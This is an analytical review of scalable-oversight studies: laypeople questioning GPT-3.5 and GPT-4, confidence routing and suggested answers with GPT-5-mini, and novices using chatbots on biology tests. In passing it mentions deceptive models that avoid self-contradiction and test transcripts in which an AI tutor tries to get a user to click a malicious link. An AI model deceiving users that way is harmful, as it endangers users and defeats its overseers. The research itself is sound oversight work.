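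The other questions cover contract law, the law of evidence and surgery. The researchers took them from a guide to the American bar exam and a surgery casebook, and kept only the correct option and one wrong one for each question. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 75% in every field. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment dealt only with GPT-3.5, the older and weaker model, which replied to their messages and wrote the prepared arguments that half of them saw. The researchers mention GPT-4 in describing this experiment only because they chose two of the reasoning tests that participants took afterwards for their difficulty for GPT-4. In the research experiment, GPT-4 wrote everything that participants read. The two models had the same accuracy because of how the researchers picked the questions, so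 equal accuracy doesn't mean that the models were equally capable.

### Seven minutes with GPT-3.5

For the chat experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person answered four questions, one per field. The Lojban questions here were simpler than the one about the funeral. They asked which of two sentences was grammatical, and the wrong sentence was a scrambled version of the right one. The researchers had put the questions directly to GPT-3.5 beforehand, and it had answered three of each participant's four correctly.

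Participants gave a probability for each option, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. They could not use the web. A tutorial taught them the questioning tactics that had seemed to work in 2022. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

Participants were right on 55% of the questions before the conversation and 71% after it. GPT-3.5 alone had scored 75%, so they would have done better by asking it the question and copying the answer. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Their own opinions were part of the problem, since their first answers were right only 60% of the time even when they said they were doing more than guessing. If those hunches were unrelated to the AI's errors, the AI was right two times out of three when the two differed.

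The scoring rule may also have contributed. It gave no credit for an answer of exactly 50%, whereas a coin toss would have earned half a point on average. If 8% of the final answers were exactly 50%, the rule alone would account for the four-point deficit.

Recchia and colleagues used *log-odds* to measure how far a conversation moved people toward the AI's initial answer. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% about 1.1 and 90% about 2.2. Participants moved toward the AI's answer by an average of 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would have ended at 82% when the AI was right and 69% when it was wrong. Participants therefore had some sense of when to doubt the AI, but they still ended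 up favoring its wrong answers on average.

### How people caught the AI's errors

Each of the 192 participants received one wrong answer from the AI. In 72 of these cases (37.5%), the participant still ended up with the right answer, a lower rate than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations to find out what had happened.

| What happened | Conversations |
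|---|---|
| Participant exposed contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| Participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| Participant apparently entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| Participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| Participant broke the rules and consulted another source | 1 |

Participants needed no skill in the 20 conversations where GPT-3.5 changed its answer, because they could have believed everything it wrote. These conversations also explain part of the smaller shift toward wrong answers, since participants sometimes abandoned the AI's initial answer at the AI's own suggestion.

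The top row is the best evidence in this experiment that laypeople can catch an AI's errors by questioning it. Those 40 conversations account for 21% of the errors, and some must have involved luck. A participant who catches the AI in a contradiction may still have to guess which claim is true.

Questioning the AI can also lead people away from a correct answer. An overall score of 71% implies that participants missed the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the AI initially gave it. They therefore lost more by doubting the AI than they gained, at least by the experimenters' scoring. Reading those conversations in the same way would show how often a meaningless contradiction was the cause.

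Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions will keep working. A model may consistently make the same false claim, as the 2022 assistant did about leadership styles, and a competently deceptive one would avoid contradicting itself.

### Arguments for both answers

Before chatting, half of the participants could read two arguments, one for each option, that GPT-3.5 had written in advance. Since only one option was correct, at least one argument had to contain a mistake, and participants could start by looking for it.

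The group with the arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the group without them. A direct test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved (p = 0.43), so these results don't establish that the arguments helped. This holds even though only the group without the arguments scored significantly below the AI's 75% (p = 0.003, compared with p = 0.37 for the other group).

The arguments did make people more skeptical. People who saw them moved toward the AI's initial answer by an average of 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 in the other group. Starting from 50%, that is a move to 74% rather than 83%. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers also found that people with the arguments were more accurate when the AI's initial answer was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. Recchia and colleagues point out that Zachary Kenton and colleagues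 saw a similar result in 2024 with language models as judges. Reading both sides also helped those judges when the stronger model was wrong, but they did worse when it was right.

If the benefit is real, its effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose seeing both sides makes people 16 points more accurate on questions the AI gets wrong and changes nothing else. They would gain four points overall with an AI that is right 75% of the time, but less than one point with an AI that is right 95% of the time, which is too small a gain for a study of this size to detect.

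The group without the arguments had the better Brier score, 0.329 against 0.376 (lower is better). The researchers probably added the squared gaps for both options, which doubles every score. On the undoubled scale, saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and a group that is right 73% of the time could score 0.376 only by being almost certain when wrong and barely above 60% confident when right. On the doubled scale, saying 50% every time would score 0.50, and always giving the AI's initial answer 75% would score 0.375. If so, the group with the arguments did no better than always giving that answer 75%, and the group without them did somewhat better. Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to the group without the arguments putting more trust in an AI that was usually right. With a less accurate AI, the group with the arguments might well have scored better.

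### Open consultancy as a baseline

In the research experiment, participants read a single GPT-4 answer with its reasoning, rather than chatting with the AI as before, and decided whether to believe the answer. This is *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for the answer it selects. In ordinary consultancy, experimenters assign the AI an answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong.

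Ordinary consultancy gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones, but it also makes copying the AI useless, since copying scores 50%. Suppose that people score 60% with ordinary consultancy and 70% with a new oversight method. If the AI would have been right 75% of the time when free to choose its answer, people would have done better to believe it than to use the new method, even though the method improved on ordinary consultancy. Ordinary consultancy also cannot show how people's judgment changes when they know that the AI is usually right, which Recchia and colleagues wanted to study.

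Debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, had already beaten ordinary consultancy in experiments with human judges. But when Recchia and colleagues published their paper in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, they knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Methods are also hard to compare because the experiments used to test debate do not carry over to other methods, according to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*.

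These experiments also use a version of open consultancy that is fairly easy to beat. Fabien Roger, who described the idea in 2024, had in mind a stricter version that would have been harder to beat.

### Research with and without guidelines

The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through the online marketplace Upwork, choosing people who had done a shorter version of the task conscientiously. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, twelve from each field. They used a slider to rate their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their own research. They recorded their screens while they searched and were not allowed to use chatbots.

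Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For the funeral sentence, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, which would settle the answer, and marked both as high priority. Two more suggestions were about phrases that appear in both options, so they could not help anyone choose. The other two were about better translations and cultural nuances.

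| Average accuracy | AI's answer and guidelines | AI's answer only |
|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% |
| First wave, 67 participants | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave, 39 participants | 75% | 74% |

Someone who copied GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.19). Scores varied little within each group, which implies that the guidelines' true effect on these questions was between a loss of about three points and a gain of about one, so a large benefit is unlikely.

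One reason was the quality of the suggestions. Specialists reviewed those for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of them likely to steer a non-expert in a helpful direction, rising to 55% among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Lojban had the fewest useful suggestions, with four out of 18, and surgery had the most, with ten out of 18. The low quality overall is perhaps to be expected, because a model that has missed the decisive point in a question is poorly placed to suggest that someone look into it.

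The guidelines also made people doubt GPT-4 more, but only when it was right. People with guidelines moved less far toward its correct answers than people without them, and just as far toward its wrong ones.

In the first wave, the group with guidelines did significantly worse than the other group (p = 0.027), but this difference disappeared in the second wave. Recchia and colleagues suggest that following the guidelines may have distracted people from thinking for themselves. A more mundane explanation is that the group with guidelines had less time to search, because first-wave participants were told to start their 20 minutes before opening the question, and this group then had six suggestions to read. In the second wave, participants started the timer after reading. The second wave was also small, and because the researchers changed several things at once, it is impossible to tell which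 change mattered.

### Payment for accuracy

One of those changes was to participants' pay. In the first wave, they earned $17.50 per question whether or not they were right, plus $100 if they summarized their reasoning. In the second wave, the researchers replaced the $100 with a bonus of $15 per correct answer, which would have come to more than $500 for someone who was right three quarters of the time. They also let participants stop early once they had nothing left to look up, or continue past 20 minutes, which few did.

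The group that saw only the AI's answer scored 74% in both waves, so the bonus made no visible difference to them, although the researchers did not assign people to waves at random. Lack of effort may still explain some individual mistakes, but it is unlikely to have been the main obstacle if a bonus of this size changed so little.

The chat experiment tested incentives only weakly. The researchers told half of the participants about a £6 bonus, which they would pay only if GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions by imitating that participant's way of questioning. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference. Nobody earned it, though imitating one participant's unusually long conversations brought GPT-3.5 to 84.9%, when 85% was required. Recchia and colleagues think the imitation worked mainly by making GPT-3.5 reason for longer, rather than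 by teaching it a clever way to check claims.

### Ten people with only the web

Ten other people answered the 48 questions with web search and never saw GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had both the web and the AI. On these figures, adding the AI to web search raised the average by at most one percentage point.

Ten people are too few to establish this. Their scores varied widely, and the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from roughly 64% to 82%, so the AI could have raised accuracy by about ten points or lowered it by about eight. The researchers also added this group outside the randomized experiment and their preregistered plan, so its members may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured.

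The ten people's scores varied widely. The best two got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, while two others got only 24 and 28. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with four to six in the main groups. If all ten were equally good at research, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points, so their abilities must have differed considerably.

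Seeing the AI's answer seems to have moved everyone's score toward 75%, which is a large gain for someone who would have scored 50% alone but may be a loss for someone capable of 90%. The top two scorers among all 116 people were both in the web-only group. If the AI had no effect on anybody's score, the chance of this would be about 1 in 150. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards, but the result is enough to justify a larger test.

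Reading the AI's answer took a minute or two and helped as much, on average, as 20 minutes of searching. Disappointingly, people who had both did no better than people who had only one.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from the two best researchers. They turned 72 of the pair's screen recordings into text and trained GPT-4o to produce similar research records for new questions. Adding these simulated records did not make GPT-4o more accurate than asking it the question directly. This is a weak test of the two researchers' skill, because the model generated made-up web pages in place of the real ones they had read.

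### How well the questions resisted search

Participants in the research experiment did barely better than chance before they saw the AI's answers. Their average log-odds for the correct answer were equivalent to about 54%, so the questions were too hard for them without help. But the web-only group's 73% is equivalent to knowing 46% of the answers and guessing the rest. The corresponding share of known answers for GPQA's non-experts, who had more training and searched for longer on average, was 12%.

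By that standard, these questions were not very search-resistant. The researchers had added irrelevant details and changed the wording until a Google search no longer returned the original question. This stops people from finding the answer key, but they can still learn the rule that decides the question.

The funeral sentence shows how little protection this can give. Free online dictionaries, such as vlasisku's *gismu* page, explain Lojban's root words in English. In a screen recording that Recchia and colleagues transcribed, a participant noticed which words differed and searched for "lojban klaku krixa". The results included a dictionary entry defining *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. That nearly answers the question, although the entry also calls the person who does it "a crier", which could confuse someone in a hurry.

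Law questions are harder to settle this way. The general rule against hearsay (using statements made outside court as evidence) and its many exceptions are easy to find, but a layperson still has to decide which exception applies to the facts. One participant concluded that a statement was admissible because it seemed to meet several exceptions, and so became more confident in an AI answer that was wrong.

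### Confidence after research

Like that participant, people on average became more confident in the AI's answer during their research, even when it was wrong. The reported averages allow a rough estimate of these shifts for the group without guidelines. Confidence in the correct answer rose by 1.17 in log-odds over the whole process, and people moved toward the AI's answer by 0.72 more when it was right than when it was wrong. With 36 right and 12 wrong answers, this implies shifts toward the AI's answer of about 1.98 when it was right and 1.26 when it was wrong. The table converts these into probabilities for someone who began at 50%, assuming that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones just by reading them.

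| Confidence in the AI's answer | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading it | 50% | 50% |
| After reading it | 69% | 69% |
| After research | 88% | 78% |

Research helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also made them more confident in both. Ideally, their confidence in the wrong answers would have fallen.

Recchia and colleagues blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. People who read an answer from an AI that is usually right may look for support and count every true detail in the answer's favor. In their summaries, several participants wrote that finding nothing to contradict the AI had made them more sure of it, which fits this explanation.

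People who cannot judge an answer should believe a source that is right 75% of the time, so trusting the AI is not in itself a bias. One participant gave this reason: "more often than not, AI is correct". Becoming more confident after a fruitless search can also be reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of searching turns up a contradiction 30% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Someone who starts at 75% confidence should rise to 80% after finding no contradiction and fall to 33% after finding one. Most people researching a wrong answer would therefore find nothing and be justified in becoming more confident.

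But their average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, in this example from 75% to 66%, because the few who find a contradiction lose so much confidence. The average would also fall with any other numbers, as long as searching reveals something and people weigh it correctly. Reasonable trust can therefore explain why participants believed wrong answers, but not why their average confidence in those answers rose after research.

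Participants' initial confidence may have been too low. Nobody had told them that the AI was right 75% of the time, and after reading its answer they were only about 69% confident. If checking its claims gradually taught them that it was reliable, some of the later rise in confidence was justified. If so, their confidence just after reading an answer should have increased over the 48 questions, which could be checked in the slider data. But this doesn't explain why research left them as confident in wrong answers as someone who knew the AI's track record and did no research.

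Web pages might also have misled participants. GPT-4 learned largely from text on the web, so a common misconception could produce both its error and the pages that seem to confirm it. A participant who treated those pages as independent evidence would become too confident even without favoring the AI. The results of the two best members of the web-only group are some evidence against this. They made only five and six mistakes in total, so they must have correctly answered at least seven and six, respectively, of the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A good researcher could evidently find the right answers to at least half of those questions, though perhaps an average one could not.

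Choosing what to check was also a problem, because most statements in a wrong answer can be true. If GPT-4 had mixed up *klaku* and *krixa*, its translation of "at the funeral" would still have been correct, and a participant who confirmed it would have learned nothing about which option was right. The first-wave instructions encouraged such checks by telling people who finished early to spend the remaining time verifying the AI's claims. The second-wave instructions did not, yet confidence in wrong answers still rose. Recchia and colleagues count this kind of mistake as confirmation bias, but it could equally be ignorance, since a person has to know some law to recognize which legal claim decides a case.

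An experiment could separate these explanations by showing half of the participants the AI's answer before their research and the other half afterwards. If seeing the answer early biases the search, people who see it late should catch more of the AI's errors. If the web is misleading or the subject is too difficult, both groups should miss about the same number of errors.

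## Lay raters helped by GPT-5-mini on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Recchia and colleagues asked people to judge every answer the AI gave, including the three quarters that were already right. Xu and colleagues tried to rely on people mainly where the AI's confidence seemed low. More than 420 online participants each answered some of 1,886 questions from nine sources, and GPT-5-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered all of them. Some sources test reading or fact-finding, and three consist of transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The search-resistant questions come from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

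*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that now has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Scale AI built it with the Center for AI Safety and wanted it to replace tests on which models had caught up with people, such as GPQA. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* describes the questions as "Google-proof".

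### What the raters had to work with

The raters came from a Prolific pool of people with experience evaluating AI models. They answered an average of 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question, whereas GPQA's non-experts had spent more than half an hour on each.

The raters could use the web and AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone. The survey page blocked copying and pasting, but a rater could still retype a question into a chatbot or photograph the screen. The "unaided" scores therefore come from people who had web access and an unknown amount of AI help.

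| Correct on the test questions | One rater | Majority of three raters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| All sources but one | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

GPT-5-mini's figures are for its most common answer in 20 attempts. Xu and colleagues left out the ninth source, a set of short factual questions, because the model got 98.3% of them right.

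The Diamond scores suggest that hidden copying was limited. If honest raters had only guessed and the others had copied from an AI as good as GPT-5-mini, about 31% of answers would have to be copied to produce a score of 38.3%. The true share is presumably lower, since some raters must have worked out answers themselves.

Even so, 38.3% is surprisingly high. GPQA's out-of-field PhDs got 34% on the wider set, and the filtering that produced Diamond should not have made it easier for outsiders. AI tools, AI answers in search engines and leaked answers could all have helped the lay raters.

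A flaw in the survey may also have raised raters' scores on Diamond, because the correct answer was always the first option. Xu and colleagues checked for bias by comparing how often raters chose the first option on Diamond (38.2%) and on other multiple-choice questions (20.9%). But the first option on Diamond was always right, so this comparison cannot separate bias from knowledge. If raters who didn't know the answer picked the first option 25% of the time, as expected from blind guessing, then raters knew about 18% of the answers. If they picked it 35% of the time, raters knew only 5%. The lower rate on other questions gives no sign of a habit of picking the first option, though some of those questions had as many as 11 options.

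### Routing by confidence

The first way of combining people and AI keeps them apart and chooses between their answers. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini answers a question 20 times and states its confidence each time. Its most common answer counts, with the average confidence of the replies that gave it.
2. Three raters answer the same question. Their majority answer gets a confidence figure in the same way.
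3. The researchers use 40% of the questions to find out how often answers at each level of confidence are right, and rescale the figures to match.
4. On the same questions, they look for the cut-off that gives the most correct answers. Below it, the raters' answer replaces the AI's.
5. They apply the cut-off to the remaining 952 questions.

With a cut-off of 40%, for example, the AI's answer would stand if its confidence were 55%, but the raters would decide if it were 30%. There are two stricter versions. In one, the raters decide only if they are also confident enough, and in the other, only if they are also at least as confident as the AI.

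The best version answered 69.3% of the 952 questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a gain of four questions. Three of the four came from a set of factual questions that people can look up, and one came from GPQA Diamond. Routing made no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

The table shows who was right on each question, using majority votes. The figures for the two search-resistant sets follow from the published percentages.

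| Who was right | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | All 952 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 6 | 390 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 11 | 266 |
| Only the raters | 9 | 5 | 85 |
| Neither | 19 | 66 | 211 |

Routing questions to the raters instead of the AI can gain only on the 85 questions (8.9%) where the raters were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect router would reach 77.8% accuracy. Routing questions to the raters at random would lose about three correct answers for each one it gained.

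The AI's confidence does not identify those 85 questions well. It averaged 65% on them, compared with 77% on questions only the AI got right and 52% on questions both the AI and the raters got wrong. Raising the cut-off therefore tends to send the raters questions that they also get wrong. Routing sent them only nine of the 85, and since the net gain was four correct answers, it must have lost five correct AI answers elsewhere. Even a cut-off chosen with knowledge of the test answers would have reached only 69.5%.

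The 8.9% also probably overstates what people can contribute, because it includes lucky guesses, which no router could predict. The AI was wrong on 28 Diamond questions, and the raters got nine of these right, where blind guessing among four options would have got seven. Xu and colleagues see the most promise in the deception transcripts, which supply 28 of the 85 questions. But the AI was wrong on 49 of the yes-or-no questions about these transcripts, and tossing a coin would have got 24 or 25 of those right.

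Xu and colleagues found some patterns in when the raters or the AI were right. In one set of transcripts, the raters caught attempts at social manipulation, such as coaxing out an email address, while the AI caught suspicious links. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, turned such patterns into instructions for a model that decided who should answer each question. On new questions related to AI safety, this method did about one point worse than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

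The follow-up also weakens the explanation that the gain was small because GPT-5-mini was much better than the raters. Unaided people in the follow-up scored 62.5% by majority vote, close to the main AI model's 65.3%, and on 12.7% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong. This left more room for improvement, yet confidence routing scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even though the researchers chose the best-performing rule for each set-up after seeing the results.

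### Too few questions to detect the gain

Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had 5.4% statistical power to detect a 0.4-point gain. If the true gain were that size, a study like theirs would find a significant result about one time in 18, compared with one time in 20 by chance if there were no gain.

Xu and colleagues had planned for at least 1,500 questions, based on the results of *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). In that fact-checking study, the AI scored 87.7% alone and 89.3% when combined with people, a gain of 1.6 points. But Xu and colleagues used 40% of their questions to set the cut-offs, and the gain they found was a quarter as large. Their result is compatible with no gain, and probably also with a gain of one percentage point.

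They also report a statistical model of individual answers in which routing had a highly significant advantage over the AI on 122 questions where the AI was unsure. This is hard to reconcile with the raw scores of 39.3% and 37.7%. The advantage was not significant for majority votes.

### Two suggested answers

The second method lets the AI influence the rater. GPT-5-mini gives its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, using web search or code if needed. The rater reads both, then chooses one of them or a different answer and gives a confidence rating.

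Xu and colleagues tried this only on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident within each source. The 122 test questions from this group included 12 from GPQA Diamond and 11 from Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives individual raters' accuracy and their results under the third method, sub-questions.

| Questions | Unaided | Two suggested answers | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
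| AI wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

The two suggestions raised accuracy by about ten points, to roughly the AI's own 37.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points (p = 0.006). The 5.3-point rise on the other questions was not significant (p = 0.213).

"Wrong" refers to the AI's main answer, so one of the two suggestions could still be correct. When the main answer was wrong, raters took a suggestion 61% of the time and were right in 22% of those cases. When they rejected both suggestions, they were right 28.9% of the time. When the main answer was right, raters took a suggestion 77% of the time, but only 60.9% of all their answers were correct, so they must have picked the wrong suggestion at least 16% of the time.

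Xu and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made people rely on the AI too much, which is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The two gains differ by 12 points, with a standard error of at least seven, so the difference is not itself significant. The unaided raters were also right on only 19.3% of the questions the AI got wrong, so there were few correct answers that the suggestions could have led them to change.

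Shi and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They collected ratings on 3,957 questions, without singling out those where the AI was unsure. On the questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time by majority vote, while raters who saw three suggestions from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. On the questions that Sonnet got right, raters who saw its suggestions did 7.3 points better than unaided raters. The researchers did not assign people to the conditions at random, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole 16-point drop.

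The suggestions also made the raters' mistakes more alike. In the study by Xu and colleagues, taking a majority vote of three unaided raters raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%. When raters had suggestions, voting raised it only from 38.3% to 38.5%. The suggestions therefore improved a single rater's accuracy by about ten percentage points, but a three-rater majority's by only about three. On Diamond, the majority got six of the 12 questions right with or without suggestions. On Humanity's Last Exam, suggestions raised the majority's score from none to two of the 11 questions.

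In some Diamond questions where raters passed over a correct suggestion, the correct one was the second of two. Xu and colleagues suspect that raters fixated on the first. Shi and colleagues randomized the order of the suggestions, but raters still rarely chose a correct one that the AI had ranked below a wrong one. Among raters who picked a suggestion in such cases, only 11% chose the correct one in a set of questions about deception, and 16% in a set about which reply better suits a conversation. The order on the page is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. Perhaps the AI's top-ranked answer came with a more convincing explanation.

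### Sub-questions for the parts the AI is unsure of

With the third method, the rater helps to build the answer instead of choosing one. GPT-5-mini splits the question into parts, answers each part and gives a confidence level for each answer. Where that level is below 80%, the rater must supply an answer. The rater can also see and correct the AI's other answers. GPT-5-mini then combines everything into a final answer.

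For the invented chemistry question about adding a methyl group to a ring, the parts might be what the base does, which side of the ring reacts, what the product looks like and how many kinds of carbon it contains. If GPT-5-mini's confidence were only 60% on which side reacts, the rater would look up just that part. This way, a non-expert would know what to search for.

The majority score rose by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam and fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, but both figures come from very few questions.

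| Correct by majority vote | Unaided raters | Two suggested answers | Sub-questions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 11 questions | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond, 12 questions | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

If two questions changed, they would both change in the same direction by chance half the time. At least five must have changed to explain the fall on Diamond, and five would all change in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. The fall may well be real, but its size is very uncertain. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is almost no evidence of a real effect. Two suggested answers produced the same gain there, although Xu and colleagues write that only sub-questions scored above zero.

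The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam concerned a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata and the angles at which a textile is permeable. By their reading, the sub-questions gave raters something definite to look up. The one success on Diamond was a chemical synthesis that already came in steps. They found that the 11 failures required several pieces of specialist knowledge at once, such as interpreting a spectrum while working out a molecule's symmetry.

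In some of these failures, GPT-5-mini answered every part with at least 90% confidence, leaving nothing for the rater to do, yet its final answer was wrong. The method sends people to the parts where the AI is less confident, so it tends to miss confident mistakes, as routing does. The AI can also leave out an essential part, as in some logic puzzles where it translated each statement into formal notation but never made solving the puzzle one of the parts.

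When GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions, the majority answer was wrong on all 17 deception questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini's ten questions were about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

Shi and colleagues revised the method so that the model, now Google's Gemini, had to state the overall goal and explain how each part served it. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, aided raters were right only 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for unaided raters. On the largest set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so most raters were only checking its answers.

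## Novices with several chatbots on biology tests

Xu and colleagues' raters spent about three minutes on each question and saw suggestions from one small model. Zhang and colleagues gave people hours per question and a choice of leading models. Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carried out this second study and released it in February 2026. It used eight sets of biology problems, and AI-assisted novices did better than web-only novices on seven of them. The AI-assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four tests experts took, but they usually scored lower than the best model working alone.

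### Ten people, two conditions

Six of the eight sets were written tests. In one condition, participants could search the web but had to avoid chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. In the other, they could also use several of the strongest models of 2025 as much as they liked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages, more than any other model. On 37.5% of tasks, participants also used Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web at length and writes a report.

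Participants had up to 90 minutes per question on four of the written tests, four hours on Humanity's Last Exam, and six hours on World Class Biology, whose questions have up to five parts. Every 30 minutes, they entered their best guess and their confidence in it from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last entry. They earned $28 an hour.

Of the study's 57 participants, only ten took the written tests, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and worked on the two coding tests. Most of the ten had studied subjects such as English, film, communications or psychology. At least one may not have been a complete novice, because they mentioned past laboratory work in their notes on a LAB-Bench question in the web-only condition.

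The six tests had 206 questions, and on most of them two people answered in each condition, so the ten people must have given nearly 800 answers. That is plenty of answers for comparing questions, but ten people are too few for comparing people. Because the same people worked in both conditions, differences in ability largely cancel out. But one or two people unusually good or bad at using chatbots could have shifted every score in the AI condition, and a different ten people might have gained noticeably more or less from AI.

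Alternating between conditions may also have affected how hard people tried. Participants who had already used a chatbot knew what they were missing in the web-only condition, and the rules let them stop once they felt stuck. One web-only participant wrote that they wanted a model for specific facts "rather than resorting to Reddit". If people gave up sooner without AI, the study overstates how much AI helped. But they may also have learned some biology from the chatbots and used it in the web-only condition, which would make AI look less useful. The study also relied on participants' honesty to keep AI out of the web-only condition.

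### Scores on the written tests

| Test and number of questions | Web-only novices | AI-assisted novices | Experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 60 | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 37.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 40 | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 40 | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench, 28 | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
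| Humanity's Last Exam, 18 | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |

A dash means the study had no such group or shows its score only in a graph. The Gemini figure comes from an earlier evaluation by the makers of the virology test, and TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported it in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in the same evaluation. Newer models score 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026).

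The first three tests consist of select-all questions, whose all-or-nothing scoring makes moderate differences in knowledge look very large. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, a score of 5.1% would mean judging 65% of individual statements correctly, and a score of 27.7% would mean 83%. By the same estimate, the experts judged 81% correctly. The AI condition also did better at every checkpoint by Zhang and colleagues' count of wrong and missing ticks.

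Novices with only web access scored 5.1%, close to what they would have scored by guessing at random on questions with four statements. They had up to 90 minutes per question, but their scores hardly rose during that time. The virology questions were therefore much more search-resistant than Recchia and colleagues' law and surgery questions.

### The comparison with experts

The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had at most 30. The extra time mattered at least on the pathogen test, where the assisted novices' scores rose as they worked. It would be fairer to compare the experts' final answers with the guesses the researchers collected from the novices after 30 minutes.

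On the virology test, the assisted novices scored 5.5 percentage points higher than the experts. That lead could easily be due to chance, because the novices gave only about 120 answers and their score has a standard error of about four points, even before allowing for the small number of people. On the pathogen test, the novices led by ten points, based on about 80 answers, and this lead is more likely to be real. On the molecular biology test, the experts led by seven points.

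TIME reports that the virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. The experts' score in the table is almost identical, so it presumably comes from that earlier testing, not from experts who worked alongside the novices. Scale AI claims in its summary that an LLM can sometimes make up for years of biology study within hours. The scores support this only for answering written questions, and only in comparison with experts who had at most a third of the novices' time.

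### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an *odds ratio*, which compares odds instead of percentages. They also report that, after statistical adjustment, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high when the percentages are compared directly.

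At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which convert to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. The small difference from "over 17%" comes from rounding, since a starting accuracy of 4.8% would give 17.3%. With a starting accuracy of exactly 5%, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to 12% and 27%.

When correct answers are rare, the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies are fairly close. They move apart as the starting accuracy rises.

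| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI, at an odds ratio of 4.16 | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

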